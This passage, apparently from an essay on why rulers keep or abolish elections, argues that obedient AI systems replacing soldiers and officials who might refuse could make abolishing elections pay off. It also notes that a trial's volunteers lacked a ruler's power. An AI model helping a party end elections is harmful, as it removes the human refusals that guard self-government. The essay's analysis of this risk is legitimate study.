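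If obedient AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help, $a$ could rise sharply. If $a$ reached 90%, even a party that expects to win four out of five elections would gain by abolishing them. A good process could then end even though most people still had reasons to keep it.

Rulers who doubt their own values have more reason to keep elections, because their critics may be right. Intellectual humility might therefore matter most among people with the power to end debate. The volunteers in Mahjabin and Baten's trial had no such power, so the trial doesn't show whether a ruler would respond the same way.
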